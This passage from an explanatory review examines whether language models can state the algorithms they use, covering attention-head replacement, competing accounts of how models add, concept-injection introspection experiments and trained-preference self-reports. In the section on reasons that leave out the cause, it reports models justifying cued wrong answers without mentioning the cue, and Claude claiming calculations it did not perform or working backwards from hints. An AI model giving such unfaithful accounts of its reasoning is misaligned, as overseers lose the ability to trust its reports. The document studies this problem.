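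Each function's score is the intersection over union of its predicted attention weights and the head's real ones. For every pair of tokens, the smaller and larger of the two weights are identified, and the sum of the smaller weights is divided by the sum of the larger ones. If a head gives a weight of 0.8 to the first token and 0.2 to the previous one, a function that puts all the weight on the first token scores 0.8/1.2, or 67 per cent. A very simple function can therefore score quite well, and functions that attend mainly to the first token were the best match for a substantial share of GPT-2's heads.

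Functions written for one head often fitted another head better, so Hayes and colleagues also searched the whole collection for the best match to each head. They give two sets of averages, which disagree:

| Model | Heads | Best function, main text | Best function, appendix | Function written for that head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 144 | 69% | 61% | 46% |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 704 | 74% | 67% | 28% |
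| Llama-3B | 672 | 79% | not reported | not reported |

BERT, the fourth model, matched much less well. Its heads can attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones, which makes their patterns harder to predict. Hayes and colleagues conclude from the main-text figures that larger models are easier to describe. But in the appendix they call Llama-3B's scores generally moderate, in contrast to the high-confidence matches in GPT-2, so the trend is uncertain.

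For 96 per cent of GPT-2's heads, the best function was one that the language model had written for a different head. The method is therefore closer to choosing from a catalogue of common attention patterns than to translating each head. The functions also work directly from the text, while a head in a late layer works from activations that earlier layers have computed. Some functions can use spaCy, a language-processing library whose English parser is a trained neural network. Even a perfect match would show where a head attends without explaining how the model computes this.

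Hayes and colleagues then replaced the models' real attention weights with the functions, starting with the best matches. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. With a quarter of the heads replaced, the smallest average increase they report is 16 per cent. Functions from the wrong category raised perplexity by over 1,000 per cent within the first 5 to 10 per cent of heads replaced.

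Switching the same heads off is a more demanding comparison. In GPT-2 and Llama-3B, the functions did better than switching heads off at every level tested. In TinyLlama, they did no better until about a quarter of the heads had been replaced. Hayes and colleagues think the best-matched heads are largely attention sinks, which put most of their weight on an uninformative token and contribute little.

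On six question-answering tests, the researchers could replace 30 to 40 per cent of the heads with functions without a significant loss. Switching heads off was nearly as harmless on the same tests until about half of GPT-2's heads and a third of TinyLlama's were off. The researchers conclude that their method almost completely captures what the replaced heads do, but the tests can't show this if the model does equally well without those heads. The perplexity results for GPT-2 and Llama-3B are better evidence, because the functions preserved predictive performance that deleting the heads destroyed.

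### How much of a large model the code covers

Some of an attention head's weights determine where it attends, and others determine what it copies. The functions that Hayes and colleagues wrote replace only the effect of the first group. In each layer of GPT-2 small, that group makes up about a sixth of the weights, the weights for copying make up another sixth, and the MLP has the remaining two thirds. Functions that replace the attention patterns of a quarter of the heads therefore substitute for about 4 per cent of the weights in the layers. The heads that are easiest to replace also tend to matter least.

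MLPs are harder to write as code than attention heads. An attention pattern shows which positions read from which, so a person can look at it and guess a rule. An MLP in GPT-2 small takes a vector of 768 numbers, which has too many possible values to list. Friedman and colleagues can print their MLPs as tables only because they restrict each one to two inputs with a few values each.

Such tables grow quickly with vocabulary size. Huang and colleagues extracted a D-RASP program from a model that copied strings written in an alphabet of 16 symbols. The model had an MLP that combined the current symbol with the previous two, which they could describe as a table of all 4,096 three-symbol combinations. With GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the same table would have more than $10^{14}$ entries.

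Stored knowledge has to go into a program as data, and the Transformer Program for finding names in news reports already contains a good deal of it. The program sorts a vocabulary of 10,000 words into groups, one of which includes Australia, France, Spain and England, and treats a word that follows "at" or "in" as more likely to be a place. The preposition rule takes only a few lines of code, but the word lists can't be shortened. A large language model stores far more facts, which are spread through its weights, and nobody has sorted them into lists.

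Huang and colleagues doubt that a whole language model could be written as a simple RASP program, because its training data include so much grammar and world knowledge. They think it more plausible that language models contain short programs for particular tasks. Their main example is induction heads, which researchers have found in real language models. They have not yet tried their method on a language model.

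## What language models say about their methods, compared with measured circuits

Researchers have traced how several language models carry out small tasks, though nobody has decompiled a whole model. They can ask a model how it did one of these tasks and compare its reply with the traced mechanism. Addition suits this comparison because several groups have studied it and because it has a standard school method, which a model could easily repeat from its training data whether or not it used that method.

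### Claude's account of 36 + 59

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) studies Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The researchers trained a replacement model in which 30 million features replace the original's MLP neurons. Each feature is active on few inputs, and many have a recognisable meaning, such as "the sum ends in 5". For a given prompt, the researchers mapped which features influenced one another and the answer. They then tested the map by suppressing or swapping features in the original model.

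On 36 + 59, they found two paths that run in parallel:

- **Rough size.** Features for adding something near 57 feed a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. That one feeds a feature for a sum near 92.
- **Last digit.** Features for a number ending in 9 feed a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. That one feeds a feature for a sum ending in 5.

The model answers 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5. The school method also gets 95, but it works from right to left. It adds 6 and 9 to get 15, writes the 5, carries the 1, and adds 3, 5 and 1 to get 9.

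When the researchers asked Claude how it got 95, it described the school method, including the carried 1. They also traced the 95 in this longer conversation and found the same features as before, so the different wording had not changed the model's method. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the model learns to explain arithmetic by simulating explanations people wrote, but has to learn to do arithmetic without such a guide.

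Claude's reply was partly right, because the method it described and the traced one both use a memorised result for 6 and 9. But nothing in the traced paths corresponds to the carry or the separate sum of the tens that Claude described.

An intervention could show which of the two methods the model uses. Lindsey and colleagues swapped the last-digit feature in a different task, predicting a journal article's publication year from its volume number. Replacing the feature for 6 and 9 with one for 9 and 9 changed the prediction from 1995 to 1998. This confirms that the feature affects the last digit, but it doesn't rule out carrying, because 6 + 9 and 9 + 9 both carry a 1. A better test would swap in a feature for 1 and 2 during 36 + 59. The school method would then give 83, since nothing is carried, while the two paths should give 93, the number closest to 92 that ends in 3.

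Lindsey and colleagues say the tracing method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even their successful cases capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The method also doesn't explain why attention heads attend where they do. The evidence that the two paths exist is therefore stronger than the evidence that no carrying takes place.

### Other accounts of how language models add

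Studies of other models describe addition differently, so the ground truth for a self-description is itself in dispute.

Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a helix to GPT-J's representation of numbers and argue that the model adds by rotation, much as small modular addition networks do. The helix combines a straight line, which represents a number's size, with circles on which numbers repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100. To add 36 and 59 on the circle of period 10, the model would add their angles, 216° and 324°, to get 540°. This is equivalent to 180°, the position of 5. On the circle of period 100, the angles are 129.6° and 212.4°, and their sum, 342°, is the position of 95.

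In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the two helices to the final position. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later MLPs turn it into an answer. But Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the computation that combines the two helices, so the rotation is still a hypothesis.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, looked at single neurons and concluded that models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than a unified algorithm. On 226 − 68, for example, one neuron in Llama-3-8B is active because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the scores of answers in that range. Other neurons respond to other patterns, such as whether a number is even. The correct answer, 158, gets the highest score because many neurons each add a little to it.

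Nikankin and colleagues found that about 200 neurons (1.5 per cent) per layer in the second half of the network were enough to reproduce most of the model's arithmetic. An automated procedure matched 91 per cent of these neurons to a heuristic from a list the researchers had drawn up. Disabling all the neurons for one heuristic lowered accuracy on the problems it applied to by 29 percentage points on average, from 95 per cent. The researchers acknowledge that their list reflects patterns people can recognise, which may not be the ones the model uses.

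Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) report in *Modular Arithmetic* that different groups of neurons produce the units, tens and hundreds digits of a sum. ("Modular" here means made of separate parts.) They ran a model on 347 + 231 = 578 and patched in the activity of the units neurons from 261 + 512 = 773. If the groups are independent, the answer should become 573. In Llama-3-8B, such patches produced the predicted answer 51 per cent of the time for units, 33 per cent for tens and 68.5 per cent for hundreds.

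Another experiment tested whether a carry moves with the units digit. Patching in the units neurons from 347 + 415, where 7 and 5 make 12, raised the probability of 572 more than that of any other answer. With the carry, the answer would have been 582. The last digit changed but the carry did not follow, so the model probably handles carries somewhere else.

In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied how Qwen3-4B adds three ten-digit numbers. The model writes the answer one digit at a time from the left, so it has to account for carries before it writes the digits to the right. They propose that it estimates a continuous quantity, the "carry potential", and rounds it down to get the carry. The carry potential is the total of the columns to the right divided by the current column's place value. In 36 + 59, the units add up to 15, so the carry potential at the tens is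 15/10, or 1.5. This rounds down to a carry of 1, and the tens digit is 3 + 5 + 1 = 9.

The proposal predicts when the model will make mistakes. With $\Phi$ for the carry potential and $\epsilon$ for random noise, the carry the model uses is

$$\hat{c} = \lfloor \Phi + \epsilon \rfloor.$$

The noise causes errors mainly when the potential is near a whole number. Wen and colleagues fitted a noise level of about 0.05. At that level, the formula predicts an error half the time when the potential is exactly 1, about 2 per cent of the time at 1.1, and almost never at 1.5. The model's actual errors followed this pattern fairly well. Pushing the activations along a direction associated with larger carries also changed the digit the model wrote, and activations near a boundary needed a smaller push. But most of the evidence comes from the final layer, and the researchers say they have not located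 the full circuit.

| Account | Models | Problems | Treatment of carries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two paths | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Two-digit addition | No separate step found |
| Clock on a helix | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama-3.1-8B | Addition of numbers from 0 to 99 | Not needed, because angles add |
| Bag of heuristics | Llama-3-8B and 70B, Pythia-6.9B, GPT-J | All four operations, with each number a single token | No separate step proposed |
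| Digit circuits | Llama-3-8B and 70B, OLMo 2 7B, Gemma 2 9B | Three-digit addition and subtraction | Handled outside the digit circuits |
| Carry potential | Qwen3-4B | Addition of three ten-digit numbers | Estimated, then rounded down |

### Whether the accounts conflict

Some of the differences come from how the models tokenize numbers. Llama-3-8B represents a three-digit number as one token and must produce the whole answer at once, while Qwen3-4B and Gemma 2 9B produce one digit at a time. Baeumel and colleagues found no units circuit in Gemma while it was producing the hundreds digit, which makes sense because it didn't need the units yet.

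Other differences come from what the researchers measured. Nikankin and colleagues count a neuron that is active whenever the sum is a multiple of 5 as a heuristic, but it also fits a wave of period 5 on Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix. Baeumel and colleagues suggest that many heuristics are fragments of digit circuits. In a small sample, they found a neuron for results from 900 to 999 in the hundreds circuit and one for even results in the units circuit. Claude's last-digit path also serves the same function as the helix's circle of period 10, and its rough-size path serves the same function as the line and the larger circle.

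The clock and the bag of heuristics do conflict on one point, which is whether the neurons work together. Kantamneni and Tegmark hold that the neurons jointly carry out one operation, the rotation. Nikankin and colleagues hold that they contribute independently and that the periodic features are only part of the mechanism. Both groups studied addition in GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so a difference between models can't explain the disagreement. Isolating the computation that combines the two helices could settle it, but neither group did so. Recent work tends to support a shared procedure, at least in Llama-3.1-8B. According to *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), this model adds numbers with a base-10 mechanism made up of circles with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and it uses the same mechanism to add hours.

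It is also unsettled whether language models add by carrying. Yan (2025), in *Addition in Four Movements*, trained simple classifiers on the activations of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. By layer 19 of 32, the classifiers detected with nearly 100 per cent accuracy whether each column produced a carry. This shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it.

"I carried the 1" might therefore be a fair description of how Qwen3-4B adds but a poor one of how Claude 3.5 Haiku does. If a model produces this statement regardless of how it adds, then even an accurate statement fails the third standard, which requires that the mechanism caused the statement.

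### Reasons that leave out the cause

A model's stated reason can also omit a cause that is visible in the prompt. Researchers can test for such a cause without tracing a circuit by adding a cue to the prompt and checking whether the answer changes.

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 on 13 reasoning tasks, using prompts with cues that favoured particular answers. One cue was a set of worked examples in which the correct option was always A. When the cues favoured wrong answers, accuracy fell by as much as 36 per cent, and the models' step-by-step explanations justified the wrong answers without mentioning the cues.

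Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar test in 2025 on reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. They added hints to the prompts and looked at the cases where a model changed its answer to match the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. Both models date from early 2025, so the figures may not hold for current ones.

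Researchers can use circuit tracing to check a model's written steps against its internal computation. In one Anthropic example, Claude needed the square root of 0.64, and its written steps matched features for the square root of 64. When a problem required the cosine of a large number, Claude claimed to have done a calculation, but the researchers found no sign of one. When they gave it a hint about the answer, Claude sometimes worked backwards to find steps that would lead to that answer.

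These failures differ from the addition case because a model could in principle report a hint by rereading the prompt, whereas the prompt contains nothing about how Claude adds. Omitting the hint therefore doesn't show that the model lacked access to it.

### Noticing an injected concept

There is also evidence that models can sometimes report on their activations. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) added an activation pattern for a word such as "bread" to a model's residual stream while asking the model whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about. To get the pattern, Lindsey recorded the model's activations after the request "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words.

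A trial counted as a success only if the model said yes, named the concept, and reported the injection before mentioning the word. The last condition matters because a model that has already written "bread" could infer the injection from its own text. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20 per cent of trials at the best layer and strength. In 100 control trials without an injection, none of the production models claimed to detect one. The injections didn't make Opus 4.1 more likely to answer yes to unrelated questions.

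Most trials failed. In one, Lindsey injected the concept "ocean" and the model denied detecting anything, then added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Stronger injections often made the replies incoherent. Success also depended on explaining the set-up to the model. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 replies suggested awareness of the injected concept. The successful replies often added details, such as how the thought felt, and he warns that the model may have made these up.

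Lindsey sets four conditions for introspective awareness. The model's description of its state must be accurate, and Claude's account of how it does addition is not. The description must also depend causally on the state, and that influence must not pass through the model's own earlier output. Finally, the model must represent that it is in the state, not just be pushed by it to say a word. Lindsey found only indirect evidence for the fourth condition.

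### How the detection works

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) uses 500 concepts to trace how an open model, Gemma3-27B, detects an injected concept. By default, a set of "gate" features in the later layers promotes the answer "No". An injection activates many "evidence carrier" features in earlier layers, which suppress the gates. When the researchers reset the gates to their values without an injection, detection fell from 39.5 to 10.1 per cent. Naming the concept relied on largely separate mechanisms in later layers.

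The ability depends on how developers train the model after its initial training on text. The researchers tested another model, OLMo-3.1-32B, at its published training stages. It could not tell injections from controls before it was trained on pairs of better and worse responses. After that training, its false positives fell to about zero while it still detected some injections. Training models to refuse requests may also hide part of the ability. When the researchers removed the direction in Gemma's activations that produces refusals, detection rose from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent at a weaker injection strength, and false positives rose from 0 to 7.3 per cent.

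One objection is that an injection may simply make a model more likely to say yes. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* cites tests by Godet on Mistral-22B, in which injections shifted answers by a similar amount on control questions, such as whether 1 + 1 = 3. Godet also found above-chance detection on a task with no yes-or-no answer, so this bias can't explain all the results.

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, avoid the problem by asking the model where a concept was injected. Their prompt contains ten labelled words. They inject a concept at one of the words or at none, and the model must give that word's label or answer "none". They score only the first token of the reply.

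| Model | Correct position when there was an injection | Correct "none" when there was not |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66% | 88% |

Random guessing among the ten positions would be right 10 per cent of the time. The researchers used the concepts that did best in earlier calibration, so accuracy for an arbitrary concept would probably be lower. Llama's reports are also much less reliable than you would expect from the average. When the labels were the digits 0 to 9 in shuffled order, it correctly answered "none" in only 13 per cent of clean trials.

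Zou and colleagues found two groups of attention heads behind these answers. One group affects whether the model reports any position, and the other, one or two heads in a later layer, helps choose the position. When they made these heads attend to a different word, the models most often reported that word's position instead. This is good evidence that an internal change caused the report, rather than anything in the text.

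### Why this is much less than stating an algorithm

An injected concept is a single state in a single run, whereas an algorithm is a rule that connects states across many inputs. The weights implement this rule, and the activations don't have to represent it. For example, while Claude works on 36 + 59, its activations represent a sum near 92 and a sum ending in 5. If Claude could report both perfectly, we would know two intermediate results, but not how it got them or what it would do with 47 + 25.

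Injected concepts are also unusually easy to put into words. The pattern for "bread" comes from a prompt containing that word, and the model already has ways of turning such a pattern into the word. But no everyday word describes a feature that adds a number near 36 to a number near 60. The gates keep the answer at "No" until a disturbance suppresses them, so detection also seems to depend on something being out of place, and ordinary addition causes no such disturbance.

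In the main experiment, the injected pattern stays in place while the model replies, whereas Claude has finished adding by the time anyone asks about its method. This difference may not be a serious obstacle, because another of Lindsey's experiments suggests that models can use some earlier activations. He put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into Opus 4.1's reply and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually called the word an accident. If he also injected the pattern for "bread" at an earlier point in the conversation, the model tended to accept the word as intended.

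Li and colleagues found that training can improve some self-descriptions, but meeting the third standard would still require a test that changes the method without changing the answers. Replacing Claude's feature for 6 and 9 with one for 1 and 2 would also change the answer, and the model might infer the swap from that. We could avoid this problem by comparing two versions of a model that add by different methods, as the clock and pizza networks do. If both versions said that they carried the 1, we would learn nothing about either method from their replies.

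## Language models trained on examples and then asked for the rule

Claude's account of addition is hard to judge because researchers still dispute how language models add. They can avoid this problem by choosing a rule themselves and training a model on examples that follow the rule but never state it. They then ask the model what the rule is and check its answer against the rule they chose. If they picked the rule at random, the model can't get it from general knowledge.

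### Nineteen functions with meaningless names

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 19 simple functions of a whole number, each named with six random letters, such as `rkadzu`. A typical training example was a few lines of Python that imported a function, applied it to a number between −99 and 98 and printed the result, which the model had to supply. If `rkadzu` adds 14, the right answer to `print(rkadzu(5))` is 19.

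The researchers repeated the fine-tuning ten times with new names, each time using 96,000 examples, none of which defined a function. About half were plain input-output pairs, roughly 2,500 per function, so the model saw each possible input to each function about 13 times. The other half combined eight of the functions with one another or with whole numbers, for example by applying one function to the output of another.

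Afterwards, the researchers asked the model to define a function as a Python lambda expression, a one-line definition such as `lambda n: n + 14`. They ran the model's code and compared its outputs with those of the true function on a range of inputs, so it didn't matter how the model wrote the definition. The prompt contained no input-output examples, and the model had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

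A model might sometimes answer `n + 14` regardless of which function it is asked about. To measure this, the researchers kept the target definition fixed and asked about the other functions' names. A model that always gave one of the 19 definitions but ignored the name would match the target about 5 per cent of the time (one in 19).

GPT-3.5 could define most of the simple functions, but its accuracy varied widely. It was right about 65 per cent of the time for $x-1$ and showed no sign of success for $x+5$. It often answered $x+1$, $x+2$ or $x+3$ for $x+5$, so it seems to have learned that the function adds a small number but not which one. It also struggled with functions that multiply and then add, such as $3x+2$. When a function's name began with "py", the model sometimes gave the text that Python prints for a function object instead of a definition.

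Treutlein and colleagues can't explain why $x-1$ worked and $x+5$ didn't, and they warn that results for single functions are noisy. Large or unusual constants were not the obstacle, since the models could define functions such as $x+883$ in a separate experiment with constants of up to about 1,000.

The models could also use what they had learned in other ways. When told that a function had returned −76, they could often give an input that would produce it, although they had been trained only to predict outputs from inputs. When given a function's definition, they could pick out its name from a list of five.

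Another experiment removed the names. The researchers chose two functions out of five and trained models on sets of three input-output pairs, each set produced by one of the two. They then listed all five functions and asked which ones could have produced the data. An answer counted as correct only if it picked exactly the right two. The models did poorly but better than the baseline, so having a name for the rule seems to help but not to be essential.

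### The stated function and the trained network

The test compares the model's definition with the function the researchers intended, which may not be the function the fine-tuned network computes. In an online discussion of the paper, one of the researchers compared each model's accuracy on inputs outside the training range with its success at giving the definition, function by function, and found a correlation of only about 0.16. He also examined one model trained on $1.75x$. It was right 82 per cent of the time outside the training range, yet its definitions included `x * 2`, `x * 2.8` and `x * 3.5`. These definitions predicted the model's own outputs much worse than $1.75x$ did, so in this case the model had learned the function but could not state it.

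A correct definition also matches only the network's behaviour, as `return (a + b) % 113` does for the modular addition networks. GPT-3.5 might add 14 by combining a rough size with a last digit, by rotating a helix, or in some other way, and the definition would be the same.

An outsider could find such a definition by querying the network, much as L* does for automata. Suppose the outsider has narrowed the candidates to $n+14$ and $3n+2$. Querying the network on 0 would show which is correct, since $n+14$ gives 14 and $3n+2$ gives 2, but querying it on 6 wouldn't help because both give 20.

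*Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (Chan and Cotterell, 2026) automates this kind of choice. A language model writes many candidate Python programs from a few examples. The algorithm groups the programs that give the same outputs on a fixed set of inputs, then queries the true output for the input expected to narrow down the candidates most. It stops when one group has more than half the total probability.

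The test used 1,114 Python functions of 2 to 74 lines, with at most 30 input-output examples for each. The best result, with the open model Qwen2.5-32B, was 41.5 per cent correct. Many of these functions are far more complicated than $x+14$, and the largest model had only 32 billion parameters, so a current model would probably need very few queries to identify most of the 19 functions.

Querying the network is a useful control for self-description. If another model of equal ability can recover the program from the network's answers, a correct statement by the network is no evidence that it has special access to itself. Treutlein and colleagues ran a partial version of this control. They put up to 200 training examples into the prompt of a GPT-3.5 model that had not been fine-tuned, and it did worse overall than the fine-tuned models. But the prompted model could not choose its own queries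 or reason in writing, so this was a weak test of what an outside model could recover.

### Classification rules and broad tendencies

Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024) asked a similar question about classification in *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?* In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) cite it among work showing that models that learn a rule implicitly can sometimes put it into words. Models could likewise state the rule for the 19 functions sometimes, but not always.

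Betley and colleagues (2025) taught models broad tendencies instead of exact rules. They fine-tuned the models on examples of risky or cautious choices, then asked them about their attitude to risk with no examples in the prompt. According to *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025), the models described their new tendencies with significant accuracy.

A description such as "I take risks" leaves out nearly everything a program would need. It doesn't determine which of two particular bets the model will choose. There are also few possible answers, so a small change in how the model talks about itself could be enough to make its answer correct. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that training a model to take risks may also have trained it to call itself risk-seeking. Their own experiment tested whether models could report a more detailed rule, one with numbers in it.

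### Reporting random preferences

Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini to choose on behalf of 100 characters. Each character made one kind of decision. Macbeth, for instance, chose between flats that differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. The researchers drew a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute. A character's score for an option $o$ was

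$$\text{score}(o) = \sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i\, o_i,$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of attribute $i$ and $o_i$ is the option's value on it, rescaled to a common range. The character always chose the option with the higher score.

Suppose Macbeth gives ceiling height a weight of −80 and floor area a weight of 40, and two flats are equal in everything else. On a scale from 0 to 1, the first flat scores 0.9 for height and 0.7 for area, so these attributes contribute −72 + 28 = −44. The second scores 0.3 and 0.2, which gives −24 + 8 = −16. Macbeth takes the second flat, but a model that relied on common sense would predict the first, because most people would prefer the bigger flat with the higher ceilings.

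The researchers trained the models on 50 choices per character without showing them the weights. They then had the models make 50 new choices per character and used logistic regression to estimate the weights behind those choices. These estimates correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, so the training had largely worked.

In separate conversations, the researchers asked each model how heavily it was weighting each attribute. The model had to report the five numbers without announcing a decision, so it had no choices of its own to look back on. The researchers then compared these reports with the weights the model was actually using.

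| Correlation between reported weights and weights in use | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model's reports, trained model's weights | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After training on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training on reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Untrained preferences, before training on reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Untrained preferences, after training on reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The first row rules out good guessing from general knowledge as an explanation for the reports' accuracy. The correlation of 0.54 in the second row shows real but limited accuracy, since the reports account for about 29 per cent of the variation in the weights.

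For the third row, the researchers trained the models on correct reports for 50 characters and tested them on the other 50, then swapped the two halves. For the last two rows, they used 100 new characters without training in any preferences for them, so the models inferred for themselves what each character would like. Training on reports improved accuracy here too. The highest correlation that Plunkett and colleagues know of for people reporting their own weights is about 0.80.

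This carry-over is the most promising part of the experiment, but it is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than the result for random weights. A model's untrained preferences are largely common sense, so an outsider might guess them. The extra training may also have taught the models how to use the scale, for example to give a negative number to an attribute the character dislikes. That would raise the correlations without teaching the models anything about themselves.

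The question also gave the models the form of the program. It named the five attributes and asked for one number for each, so the models only had to fill in the coefficients. In the functions experiment, GPT-3.5 had to find the form as well.

### Three explanations of a correct report

A model that correctly reports Macbeth's weight of −80 for ceiling height may be using a description of Macbeth's taste that training on choices stored separately from whatever makes the choices. Plunkett and colleagues say their experiments can't rule this out. The description would be accurate at first, but if later training changed the choices, nothing would make the description change with them.

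There is evidence that a network can hold a rule and the corresponding behaviour separately. In *Programming by Backprop*, Cook, Sapora and colleagues (2025) trained models on a program's code and tested whether they could carry it out, the converse of training on examples and asking for the rule. Learning the code did not by itself teach the models the behaviour.

A second explanation is self-simulation, in which the model works out what it would answer and bases its report on that. Binder and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models to predict properties of their own replies, and each model predicted its own replies better than other models could. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) found a similar advantage without such fine-tuning, on tasks such as predicting a given word of a reply before writing it. But a model can make these predictions by starting to compute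 the reply, without any information about how that computation works.

Naphade and colleagues also show that self-prediction can easily arise as a by-product of training. They trained the open model Qwen3-8B to begin its replies to certain prompts with arbitrary labels. Afterwards, it was better at answering questions such as "What will my first word likely be?", although the training included no such questions. They conclude that the model learned to reuse its answer to a prompt as its answer to a question about that prompt.

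A model would have to simulate several answers and then infer the rule from them to state a rule by self-simulation. GPT-3.5 probably could not do this internally, given how badly it did when the examples were in its prompt. A model that reasons in writing could easily work out that `rkadzu` turns 0 into 14 and 1 into 15, and conclude that the function adds 14. It would then be running the query control on itself, and an outsider could run the same control on the model.

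The third possibility is that the same thing produces both the behaviour and the report. Treutlein and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning gives the model an internal representation of each name that encodes the function. In a simple version proposed by a commenter on their work, GPT-3.5 already has something like a concept of "subtract 176", which it can calculate with and write down. Fine-tuning on examples would only have to connect a meaningless name to that concept for the model to be able to compute the function and state it.

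If this is right, a model can state a rule it learned in training only when it already has the concepts needed to express it. This might explain some of the trouble with $3x+2$, but not why $x+5$ failed when $x+883$ worked. A reply in the same discussion noted that the models learned to predict outputs much more reliably than they learned to state the function, so having the concept is evidently not always enough to state the rule.

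### Two conditions for introspection

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, set two conditions that a test must meet to establish introspection. One is privileged access, which they define as a report that depends on internal states and could not be worked out from the input alone. The other is second-order computation, in which the model represents something about its own states, such as "my answer was a guess". They compare this to reflection in programming, where a program can obtain descriptions of its own values as well as use them.

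The second condition is hard to test from outside. Singh and colleagues imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. The alteration would cause these reports, and they could be reliable, but nothing in the system would represent the activations as altered.

Singh and colleagues found that some published tests fail even the first condition. Ji-An and colleagues (2025) sorted sentences into two groups according to a model's activations, showed the model some labelled examples and asked it to label new sentences. The model's success suggested that it knew something about its activations. For one version of the task, Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the input embeddings, before any layer had processed them, and these did as well as the model or better. For another version, they made the labels unrelated to the meaning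 of the sentences, and the model's accuracy fell nearly to that of always guessing the more common label.

They also revisited whether models can detect injected concepts. In new trials, they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept, without changing its activations. When the only choices were "injection" and "no injection", Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B often reported an injection on these trials as well. Even with a third option for manipulation through the text, the models could not reliably tell it apart from injection. They may only be detecting that something is unusual. The Claude models that Lindsey tested might do better, but the researchers had no way to inject concepts into them.

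The experiments with random rules better satisfy the first condition. Nothing about the letters `rkadzu` suggests adding 14, and the original GPT-4o's near-zero correlation confirms that the prompts didn't reveal the weights. Singh and colleagues accept that Plunkett's experiment has strong controls of this kind, but say that the model's reports may still come from stored self-knowledge.

Their second condition may be stricter than necessary for stating an algorithm. The third standard requires only that the mechanism cause the statement, which rules out a description stored separately from the mechanism. A direct route from the mechanism to the words would meet this standard even if the model represented nothing about its own states.

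### Looking for a shared cause

Atkinson and colleagues looked inside the network to see whether choices and reports depend on the same weights. They repeated the preference experiment with the open Qwen3 models, training only small adapters and never training on reports. All the sizes they tried, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, learned to choose well. Only the largest began to report its new preferences accurately, and it did so long after it had learned to choose. They saved a tuned version of this model at two points in training:

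| Checkpoint | Correlation of choices with intended weights | Correlation of reports with weights in use |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

Learning to choose therefore doesn't automatically teach a model to describe accurately how it chooses. For the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, the reports even ended up negatively correlated with the weights in use, and the researchers can't explain why.

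To find where the preferences were stored, they removed the adapter from more and more layers. In the 64-layer network, the later checkpoint depended on layers five or six places earlier than the first checkpoint did. They suggest that a model can report a preference only if it stores the preference early enough in the network for its existing verbalization machinery to use.

The researchers tested this idea on the 14-billion-parameter model, which had failed to report its preferences when all 40 of its layers were trained. Training only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers made its reports much more accurate. This is good evidence that location matters, because changing it changed the reports.

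The main experiment used 32 new characters. For each one, the researchers trained a small adapter on top of the early checkpoint and another on top of the late one, using the same data. They kept only pairs in which both models chose well but the early model's reports had a correlation below 0.3 and the late model's had one above 0.9.

They then scored how much each part of an adapter contributed to the choices and, separately, to the reports. If the same parts matter for both tasks, the two lists of scores should be similar. The average similarity was 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones, on a scale where 1 means the lists are proportional. Contributions to the reports peaked at layer 38 in both groups. Contributions to the choices also peaked at layer 38 in the accurate reporters, but at layer 49 in the inaccurate ones.

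These scores only estimate causal effects, so the researchers also intervened. They ranked the adapter's weight matrices by their importance for one task, switched off all but the top few, and measured how much of the adapter's effect on the other task remained. In the models that reported accurately, 8 to 12 times fewer matrices were enough to recover a given share of that effect. This is the most direct evidence so far that a correct self-report can share a cause with the behaviour it describes. The method also works without anyone reading the reports, so it could be applied to a report that nobody knows how to check.

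But the similarity scores of the two groups overlap, and Atkinson and colleagues say the method can distinguish groups of models but not individual ones. A model with accurate reports and a low score might be what they call a "correct confabulator", whose reports are right but come from a separate mechanism. All the models with accurate reports started from one checkpoint and all those with inaccurate reports from the other, so part of the difference between the groups in the main experiment may come from the checkpoints.

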